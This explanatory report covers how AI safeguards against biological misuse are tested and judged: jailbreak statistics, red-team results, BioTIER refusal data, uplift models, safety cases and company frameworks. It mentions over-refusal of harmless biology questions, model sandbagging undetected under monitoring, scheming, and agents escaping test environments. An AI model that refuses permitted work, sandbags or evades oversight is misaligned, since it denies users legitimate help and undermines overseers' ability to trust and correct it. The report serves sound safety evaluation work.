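Suppose testers make 300 random attempts to defeat a safeguard and none succeeds. If the safeguard fails on a share *p* of attempts, the chance that it withstands all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 percent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and the chance is smaller for higher failure rates. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

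A failure rate of 1 percent would still let through 100 of 10,000 attempts. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to show that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten techniques, the testers have tried only ten techniques, and ten clean results put an upper limit of about 26 percent on the failure rate across techniques. Repeating each prompt many times doesn't solve this problem, because it gives a more precise result for those prompts but no information about others.

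Even the 1 percent limit is optimistic, because real attackers' attempts are not random. An attacker who is refused can work out why and change the request, so a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. Attackers can also share what works. If a safeguard fails on average once in 10,000 attempts, a hundredth of the limit, and 10,000 people try once each, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If someone finds a universal jailbreak halfway through and posts it online, the remaining 5,000 people can use it too.

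A red team looks for weak points, so 300 failed attacks by experts are better evidence that a safeguard holds than 300 failed random prompts, although there is no formula for how much better. Once a model is in use, a company can ban accounts that keep trying to get past the safeguard and patch jailbreaks it learns about. The number of failed attacks in a test doesn't reflect either protection, so estimating how many attackers would get through requires a separate model, like the one AISI sketches in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

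### Switching off one layer at a time

Because OpenAI let SecureBio test the layers of GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards separately, SecureBio could find the weak refusals that the classifiers masked. On 26 October, about three weeks before the model's release, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions. Some had all the safeguards that customers would meet, one had the biological classifiers switched off, and one had no biological safeguards.

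The version with no safeguards scored 69.8 percent on evading DNA-order screening, so the model was capable enough for its refusals to matter. With only the classifiers turned off, the early version refused 2.1 percent of requests. Full production safeguards blocked every request throughout the testing.

The 2.1 percent figure slightly overstates how dangerous the early version was, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. But SecureBio notes that the same help could still work for a dangerous sequence.

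OpenAI supplied the updated version, which refused every request, a week after SecureBio's preliminary report. The classifiers had compensated for the weak layer, but it still mattered because a jailbreak might defeat them, or OpenAI might switch them off for customers in a trusted-access programme. The quick repair is a good argument for giving outsiders access before release. However, OpenAI knew which task the model had failed, so a perfect score on that task is weaker evidence about similar untested tasks.

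### BioTIER and the cost of refusing too much

SecureBio also maintains a test that measures refusals of both dangerous and harmless questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts written by 15 experts and sorted into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | What they ask about | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens | No general user |
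| Biomedical Dual-Use | 149 | Research methods that someone could misuse, such as ways of engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic questions about sensitive topics | Everyone |

The researchers put each prompt to a model ten times. If the company's safety system blocks the request, they count it as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller models vote on whether the reply contains the substance of what the user asked for. A dangerous answer with a warning still counts as an answer. The prompts are direct questions with no jailbreaks, so a high score shows that a model refuses dangerous requests by default, but not that it resists attack. The test also doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

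Across 52 models, the share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also answered the smallest share of harmless prompts, 76.3 percent, while most models answered more than 98 percent. Its mistakes were mostly on basic questions about sensitive topics rather than on general biology.

Even the four models that refused most often answered many questions on one of the highest-risk themes, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. This theme accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous prompts those four models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. An average refusal rate of 95 percent therefore understates how much help an attacker could get with that theme.

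Some low scores may reflect a disagreement about policy. If a company lets any user ask about general methods of virus engineering, its safeguards could work as intended and still score badly on the middle tier. Such a policy doesn't easily explain Beam's results. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model refused 67.3 percent of the dual-use prompts but only 62.9 percent of those in the most dangerous tier.

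Scientists notice a safeguard most when it refuses a harmless question. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) describes asking models how saponin, a soap-like substance, helps remove human cells from patient samples so that a laboratory can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models tested answered. Quick, an expert molecular biologist, graded the best open-weight answers, one of which cost five cents, at 85 percent and Opus 5's at 75 percent.

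This was one question with one grader, but Constantinides and Quick also complain of erratic behaviour. Within one week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of DNA sequence, a basic idea in the field) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. They conclude that researchers whose work sets off the classifiers will need a backup model. If that backup is an open-weight model on a private computer, the user still gets the answer, and no company can watch for misuse.

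Over-refusal can appear negligible or severe, depending on which requests testers count. In Anthropic's test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, its classifiers refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. On 29 October 2026, Opus 5.5 refused about 63 percent of BioTIER's harmless prompts. The models and safeguards differed, and so did the questions. Few ordinary users ask about virology, and BioTIER deliberately includes many questions close to the boundary. The questions a virologist asks at work may be more like BioTIER's than like ordinary traffic.

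### Safeguards that change after release

A week later, by 5 November, Opus 5.5 answered 56.7 percent of the harmless prompts, up from 37.3 percent, and still refused about 99 percent of the dangerous ones, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Grok 4.7's refusal rate on dangerous prompts fell from 88.5 percent in early October to about 80 percent, while it answered slightly more of the harmless ones. Both shifts came from changes in what the company's surrounding safety system blocked, and a developer can adjust that system without releasing a new model.

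Marshall and colleagues had seen similar shifts when they retested four models in July 2026, only weeks after their first runs.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first run | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

For all four, the share of harmless prompts answered stayed within about two percentage points of its earlier level. Gemini's improvement and the later change to Opus 5.5 suggest that companies can often reduce one kind of mistake without making the other much worse. There is a trade-off for questions near the boundary, but some safeguards are poorly targeted, and better ones could help both biologists and the public.

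A system card gives results from around the time of release, so it can be out of date within weeks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. It also recommends separate results for each way a company offers a model, because trusted-access customers may face fewer safeguards than the public. Companies would report scores on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk, and their models' refusals of harmless prompts.

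Anyone with ordinary customer access can repeat a test like BioTIER, but repeating a serious red-team exercise takes skilled people and usually the company's cooperation. OpenAI has arranged to work with AISI, which began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 as ongoing work rather than a check on a single launch.

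## Turning test results into an estimate of remaining risk

An expert needed more than seven hours to break the biological safeguards on one system that AISI tested. A developer can't decide whether to release the model from that result alone. Seven hours might deter someone who is merely curious, but it is very little time for a person who plans to spend a year on a weapon. To estimate the remaining risk, the developer also has to consider how many people would try to break the safeguards and how much harm they could do.

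### The four parts of a safety case

A safety case sets out this reasoning so that other people can check it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In one of the paper's illustrations, a system must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence for those claims can be test results, expert judgement or calculations. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as which safeguards are running, who can use the model, and for how long.

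A reviewer assumes the system is unsafe and asks whether the developer's argument shows otherwise. The developer must therefore show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, when people began to doubt that fixed design rules made companies think hard enough about safety. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

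The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. A developer can't use that argument once its model crosses a capability threshold. The developer then has to show that the model's safeguards are strong enough.

### From hours of attack to a curve

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues from AISI, Redwood Research and other organisations work through this harder argument for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). The attackers in their example are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.

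The developer claims that its AI assistant could raise the risk only by helping these novices along one threat pathway. It also claims that its safeguards and procedures keep the added risk below a threshold, and that it will maintain them. Only expert judgement supports the claim about novices, and that claim leaves out a lot. For example, this safety case does not cover trained scientists like those in Anthropic's five biology cases.

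To measure the safeguards, experts write a set of dangerous requests that represents the whole pathway. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got the model to fulfill within a given number of hours. The developer combines the curves and extends them to cover longer attacks.

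Some safeguards, such as account bans, are hard to include in this test. If the developer kept banning red-teamers' accounts, the red-teamers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting them continue, telling them when they would have been banned, and adding the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods the team can't use.

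### How the uplift model works

The next step is to turn the delay into a change in risk. The table defines the symbols in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| *T* | Time an attacker invests in an attempt, which varies between attackers | Experts on the threat |
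| *f*(*t*) | How common each length of attempt is (the probability density of *T*) | Experts on the threat |
| *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Experts on the threat |
| *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) | The same chance with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| *Q* | Dangerous requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
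| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards, which also varies | The red team's curves |
| *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with a protected assistant | Calculated from the rows above |

Risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. Without the assistant, it is:

*R*(none) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

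The integral takes the chance of success for each length of attempt and averages it, giving more weight to common lengths. The risk with a protected assistant, *R*(post), has the same form, with *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) in place of *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*). The uplift is the difference:

*U* = *R*(post) − *R*(none)

The published equation for *R*(none) uses *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*), which appears to be a misprint for *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*), the term the paper defines for a world without the assistant. With the printed term, uplift would be the difference between the assistant with safeguards and the same assistant without them. Safeguards can only lower the chance of success in the paper's risk model, so the uplift would never be above zero, and every assistant with safeguards would look harmless.

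Safeguards enter the model as added time:

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

For example, a novice who makes two requests a day needs 30 days to make 60 requests. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice's chance of success after 60 days is the same as it would have been after 30 days with an unprotected assistant. This delay reduces the risk because people have only so much time to spend on the project, but it doesn't make the project impossible.

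### A worked example

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, of which half last three months and half last 12. The chances of success below are invented.

| Situation | Chance after 3 months | Chance after 12 months | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Unprotected AI | 1% | 5% | 0.6 |
| AI with safeguards that double the time needed | 0.2% | 2% | 0.22 |

With these safeguards, someone who works for 12 months gets only as far as they would in six months with an unprotected model. The 2 percent is therefore the chance of success after six months with an unprotected model, and the 0.2 percent is the chance after six weeks. Ten attempts at 0.2 percent and ten at 2 percent give 0.22 expected successes a year.

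The unprotected model adds 0.5 expected successes a year to the 0.1 that would have happened anyway. The safeguards cut this uplift to 0.12, a reduction of about three quarters. If each success killed 1,000 people on average, the remaining uplift would cause 120 expected deaths a year. A developer with a threshold of 200 expected deaths a year could release the model, while one with a threshold of 100 could not.

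The result assumes that attackers give up after the same amount of time as they would without safeguards. If they all worked twice as long in response, their chances would return to 1 and 5 percent, and the safeguards would only delay them.

The model also assumes that the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts or the damage each success would do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models these effects separately for AI-enabled cyberattacks, with one kind of uplift for a higher chance of success, another for more attacks, and a third for attacks on larger and better-defended victims. In the worked example, if a protected assistant led ten more people a year to make an attempt, with the same mix of short and long attempts, expected successes would rise to 0.33 and the uplift would nearly double, to 0.23.

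Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that all of them can be made conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. For instance, they let red-teamers start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would need answers in a particular order.

### When a safeguard suddenly fails

Because safeguards can weaken after release, Clymer and colleagues' developer follows three policies:

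- It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- It keeps testing the safeguards after release. Red-teamers can spend months on an attack, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets.
- If the estimate is heading above the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The researchers simulated a sudden failure to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. In the simulation, attempts start at random times, and a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless on a chosen day. People who are partway through an attempt keep their progress, then advance as quickly as they would with an unprotected model. With the researchers' example inputs, the annual rate of harm passed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. The developer would therefore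 have up to two months to notice the jailbreak and one month to respond.

The risk rises gradually because these projects take months, so few attackers are close to success on the day the safeguards fail. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. A well-publicised jailbreak could attract new attackers and shorten the three months.

A month is far too long for harms that unfold in days. The attack on Hugging Face took three days, and a person with a jailbroken model might work just as quickly. The developer could follow all three policies and still finish its response weeks after the damage was done. The uplift model also excludes such an attack, because it covers only attempts that last more than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open problem. For these harms, a developer has to rely more on measures that work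 before or during the attack, such as real-time blocking and automatic shutdown.

The third policy also requires control over access, so this safety case would not work for an open-weight model, however slowly the harm developed.

### Where a risk threshold comes from

The uplift model can estimate a risk but can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Other industries have had to decide this, and in nuclear power it took decades. Early US regulators required cautious designs and several layers of protection without quantifying the remaining risk. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method existed for estimating the overall risk of a standard reactor until 1975.

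After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's expert advisory committee recommended numerical safety goals. A year later it proposed trial figures, based partly on a comparison with coal. Pollution from generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours from coal would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. For the same amount of nuclear power, the committee proposed an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. Plants would also have to make further improvements at reasonable cost, tentatively up to $1 million per delayed cancer death avoided. According to the history, setting such criteria is mainly a social and political task.

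The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy that compared nuclear power with the other risks people face. The risk that an average person near a plant will die promptly from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents. A similar goal applies to cancer. The policy influenced the NRC's later decisions, although it was not a regulation.

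Countries with similar reactors have chosen different limits. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that the US limit for serious damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, while France's is ten times stricter. Britain relies less on numbers and requires operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost far too much for the improvement it brings. This principle can be combined with a limit. In the worked example, a developer whose limit was 200 expected deaths would still have to add a cheap safeguard that cut expected deaths from 120 to 60.

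In aviation, the limit for a single system comes from a target for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target for all systems together is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, so if about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

Nobody has made a similar division for AI. If ten companies each set a limit for their own model, they could all stay within their limits while together exposing the public to ten times that risk. A model can also meet a limit on uplift while the total risk remains high. If a rival's unprotected model already gave attackers the 1 and 5 percent chances in the worked example, a second model like it would add almost no risk, but society would still face 0.6 expected successes a year.

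These figures are also so strict that they are hard to copy. If there were 20 attempts a year, Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year would allow an added chance of success of only about 1 in 200 million per attempt. By the rule of three, confirming a chance that low by direct testing would require about 600 million attempts without a success.

Aircraft makers can't test every system for a billion hours, so they calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. They also have to look for common causes that could disable several parts at once. This kind of calculation is much less reliable for AI misuse, because attackers deliberately look for such causes. Sabotage posed a similar problem for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisers. It was one reason they thought nobody could show with high confidence that the risk of a large-scale fuel melt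 was much below one in 10,000 a year. They therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that a melt would release a lot of radiation.

When a probability is too hard to calculate, a regulator can require specific safety features instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this for some evacuation equipment, because too many events can lead to an evacuation, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes this approach as acceptable for safety. For AI, a regulator might require a classifier and a tested way to shut the model down, even if nobody could calculate how much each reduced the risk.

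### Proposals for AI risk tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and fixing the safeguards required for each tier in advance. The tiers might run from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and would reflect both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In the paper's example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. For minor harm, the figures are 85 and 95 percent.

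They recommend numerical tiers where there is enough data, and consider cybersecurity a good candidate. Companies already report many attacks, and AI hacking will probably cause small harms before large ones, so there should be a record to check forecasts against. The possible outcomes of losing control of an AI system vary so much that a numerical estimate might be useless. Experts would instead describe scenarios, with a full disaster for the top tier and partial versions of it for lower tiers. An agent that gets out of its test environment but does no damage might count as a partial version. If even scenarios were impractical, the tiers would be based on capabilities.

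Caputo and colleagues say that the number of tiers and the cut-offs should depend on how much risk society will tolerate, and suggest surveying affected people as one way to find out. For now, AI companies mostly make this choice. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it.

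### What an estimate is worth if its inputs are guesses

The uplift model depends on numbers that nobody knows, such as how many people will try to make a biological weapon next year and how likely a novice is to succeed after six months. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

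Such large uncertainty is a serious problem for a release decision. If the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the deaths per success in the worked example could each be three times too high or too low, the remaining uplift could be anywhere from about 4 to about 3,200 expected deaths a year. A threshold of 200 would be little use unless the estimate was far above or below it.

Choosing cautious inputs doesn't fully solve this. If the developer tripled all three inputs to be safe, the estimate would rise 27-fold, and the developer might hold back an acceptable model. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations could end up "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

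The model is more useful for comparing safeguards, because the share of the uplift that a safeguard removes doesn't depend on guesses about the number of attempts or the damage per success. In the worked example, that share is 80 percent for the three-month attempts and 75 percent for the 12-month ones, so the mix of attempts hardly matters either. The success curves still matter. AISI links to an interactive version of the model that shows how the answer changes with different inputs.

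The NRC's advisers defended numerical goals in a similar way. They expected engineering judgement to be the main basis for many decisions but thought numbers would provide a yardstick. However, engineers can study how often pumps and valves fail, and there is no comparable record of attempted biological attacks with AI.

Numbers can also make a weak argument look stronger than it is. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call a safety case "paper safety" if it merely approves a decision already made. They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on tests just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. The case for an AI model should begin with choices such as what to leave out of the training data, and should record which residual risks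 the company accepted and who accepted them.

This is a fair criticism of the uplift model, which begins with a finished assistant. The model is still worth using, because a developer that filtered its training data would still need to know whether the remaining risk was acceptable. But a company that wants to release a product shouldn't be the only one to choose the model's inputs.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

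One published safety case has received a detailed outside review. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). According to DeepMind, a model would need both situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and where it is running, and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

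Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, checked this argument with Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering. (The lead author is Stephen Barrett, not the Barrett who led the 2022 guidance on AI risk.) Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. Later they made their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, looked for counter-examples and built three opposing arguments. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

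The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit but found that it left out basic information.

| What the reviewers needed | What they found in the published case |
|---|---|
| The decision it supports | No clear statement of whether it informed a release or was only research |
| A definition of severe harm | None, so they used their own: over $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties |
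| A description of the system | No indication of whether it included tools, long-term memory and guardrails |
| The setting | "Internal deployment", which could mean a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| When the case expires | No account of what behaviour would make it invalid |
| An analysis of possible hazards | None published |

They also challenged DeepMind's reasoning that ordinary oversight stops humans from causing severe harm unless they are extremely skilled at evading oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. Losses in the UK alone were estimated at $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

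The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight one, since Knight's loss falls short of the $1 billion in the reviewers' definition. Both incidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and cause enormous damage, which weakens DeepMind's claim about human oversight. But both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose.

Barrett and colleagues judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it would lack them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This matters more for newer models, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when told to evade monitoring. The reviewers also argued that tests of a finished model can't justify a high-stakes release without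 evidence about how the company developed the model and manages its risks. Feakins and colleagues make a similar argument.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. Some of the gaps would matter much less in a research paper. Barrett and colleagues say the shortcomings reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to DeepMind.

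They recommend that developers state the purpose of a safety case, define the harm and the system, and say which parts of the argument they consider weakest. Reviewers should analyze the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that they don't simply adopt its assumptions. If some evidence is confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain what it supports and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

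Time may be the biggest obstacle. This review took about four months of one person's working time and covered only one round of criticism, with no further exchange between the reviewers and DeepMind. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. A thorough review is unlikely to fit into three weeks unless the developer shares its argument while it is still building the model. Reviewers could then check the definitions and the list of hazards before the final test results arrive.

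## What company safety frameworks commit to

An outside reviewer can hold a company only to what it has promised, and most of those promises are in its safety framework. To check a promise about a safeguard, the reviewer has to know which harm the promise addresses, which safeguard the company will use and how well that safeguard must perform. The reviewer also has to know what the company will do if the safeguard falls short, and who decides.

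### One promise from each of three companies

The table compares what three companies promise about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's column is based on its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The other two columns are based on the versions of those companies' frameworks that METR compared in December 2025.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
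|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | People with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | A novice creates a known threat | Attackers with low to medium resources cause additional harm at a severe scale |
| Which safeguard? | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security | "Robust and effective" safeguards, with a list of possible ones | Measures that the company "may include" |
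| What level of performance? | Classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No figure for misuse safeguards, but RAND level 2 for security |
| What if it falls short? | Anthropic reports the change, usually in its next Risk Report | OpenAI does not deploy the model | A condition for holding the model back, with little detail |
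| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, who can overrule an internal Safety Advisory Group | Unclear |

The last row draws partly on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the advisory group. It also says nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

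All three companies describe the harm and the attacker fairly clearly, but they are much vaguer about how well the safeguard must work. Anthropic comes closest to a measurable standard, because it has published test results for those first classifiers. However, it doesn't say which test it would use to compare new classifiers with them, and a new classifier could do better on the attacks of 2025 but worse on those of 2026.

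OpenAI's promise may already be changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to meet that threshold. The attack on Hugging Face gave the company good reason to rewrite its rules. But when a company revises its rules just as a model reaches one of their thresholds, outsiders have to compare the old and new versions closely to see whether the rules have become stricter or weaker.

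### Twelve frameworks, 780 judgements

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management. Two of them made the 780 initial judgements, and two others reviewed every score. A framework got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent for meeting the highest standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

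Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent, but SaferAI had helped write its framework, so its ranking warrants some caution.

Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best answer |
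|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies received some of their lowest scores on preparing for unfamiliar dangers. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that aren't already on its list. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. No company stated its risk threshold as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what chance of that harm it would accept.

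The frameworks look much more complete in METR's review, which recorded whether each one contained certain elements but did not score them. All twelve described safeguards for released models, eleven covered the security of model weights, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

The two studies are compatible, because a framework can contain a condition that commits the company to very little. METR counts xAI among the companies with conditions for halting a release. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's condition, that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable." Meta makes a firmer promise to stop, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could be free to continue if a rival had an equally dangerous model. No framework scored above 50 percent for a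 clear commitment to stop.

SaferAI's scores rate companies' written frameworks, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A company could also score well for a detailed threshold that was set too high to catch anything.

### A target for the safeguard as well as the danger

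For each risk, Stelling and colleagues ask companies to set a measurable threshold for a "key risk indicator", which measures the danger, and another for a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguard works. If the danger reaches its threshold, the safeguard must meet its own, and the company should pause development or deployment if it can't achieve that. The company should also explain why a safeguard that meets its threshold would keep the residual risk acceptable.

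In a hypothetical case, a company runs a trial and finds that novices with its model complete twice as many laboratory tasks as novices without it. The company then releases the model only if a red team fails to find a universal jailbreak in 200 expert hours.

Companies have made more progress in defining dangers measurably than in defining safeguards measurably. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI includes achieving a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no company scored above 10 percent for setting measurable targets for misuse safeguards. Google DeepMind did somewhat better on security because it uses RAND's security levels.

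The target also has to reflect how attackers behave. Stelling and colleagues suggest, for example, a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. An attacker who kept trying could still get past such a safeguard, so a better target would probably be the number of hours an expert would need to break it.

A company can publish a dated goal for its safeguards work and report on it, as Anthropic has done. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 for the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. By January 2027, its own methods for finding jailbreaks had to do at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. In October it reported that it had finished early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological classifiers from April to September.

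This goal is much easier to check than a promise of "robust" safeguards. But it measures the strength of the attack rather than the defence, because an excellent red team might find that the classifiers are weak. Anthropic also judged its own result.

### Are nuclear power and aviation a fair yardstick?

SaferAI based its criteria on how industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk, and Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational. AI companies can fairly object that those industries had decades to develop their methods and that attackers make AI risk harder to calculate. These differences help explain why even the best existing answers score only 39 percent on risk analysis.

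There is also reason to expect more planning from AI companies. The aviation and nuclear industries learned much from accidents, but an AI catastrophe might be impossible to reverse, and models could gain dangerous abilities before anyone has built safeguards against them.

The comparison with other industries is fairest for governance, because appointing a senior risk officer or arranging an audit requires no new science. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. For companies that reject the comparison, the 54 percent in the table is a fairer standard. It is three times the median, but it is based only on promises that AI companies have already made, although a small company might be unable to afford all of them.

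### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The next table compares these grades with SaferAI's scores.

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, 2026 | Overall index grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
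| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | F | F |

The two assessments largely agree, even though they were done at different times and with different methods. SaferAI didn't score the last four companies because they had no framework to assess, though Mistral had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. No company got better than a D+ in the index's "existential safety" category, which covers plans for keeping far more powerful AI under control.

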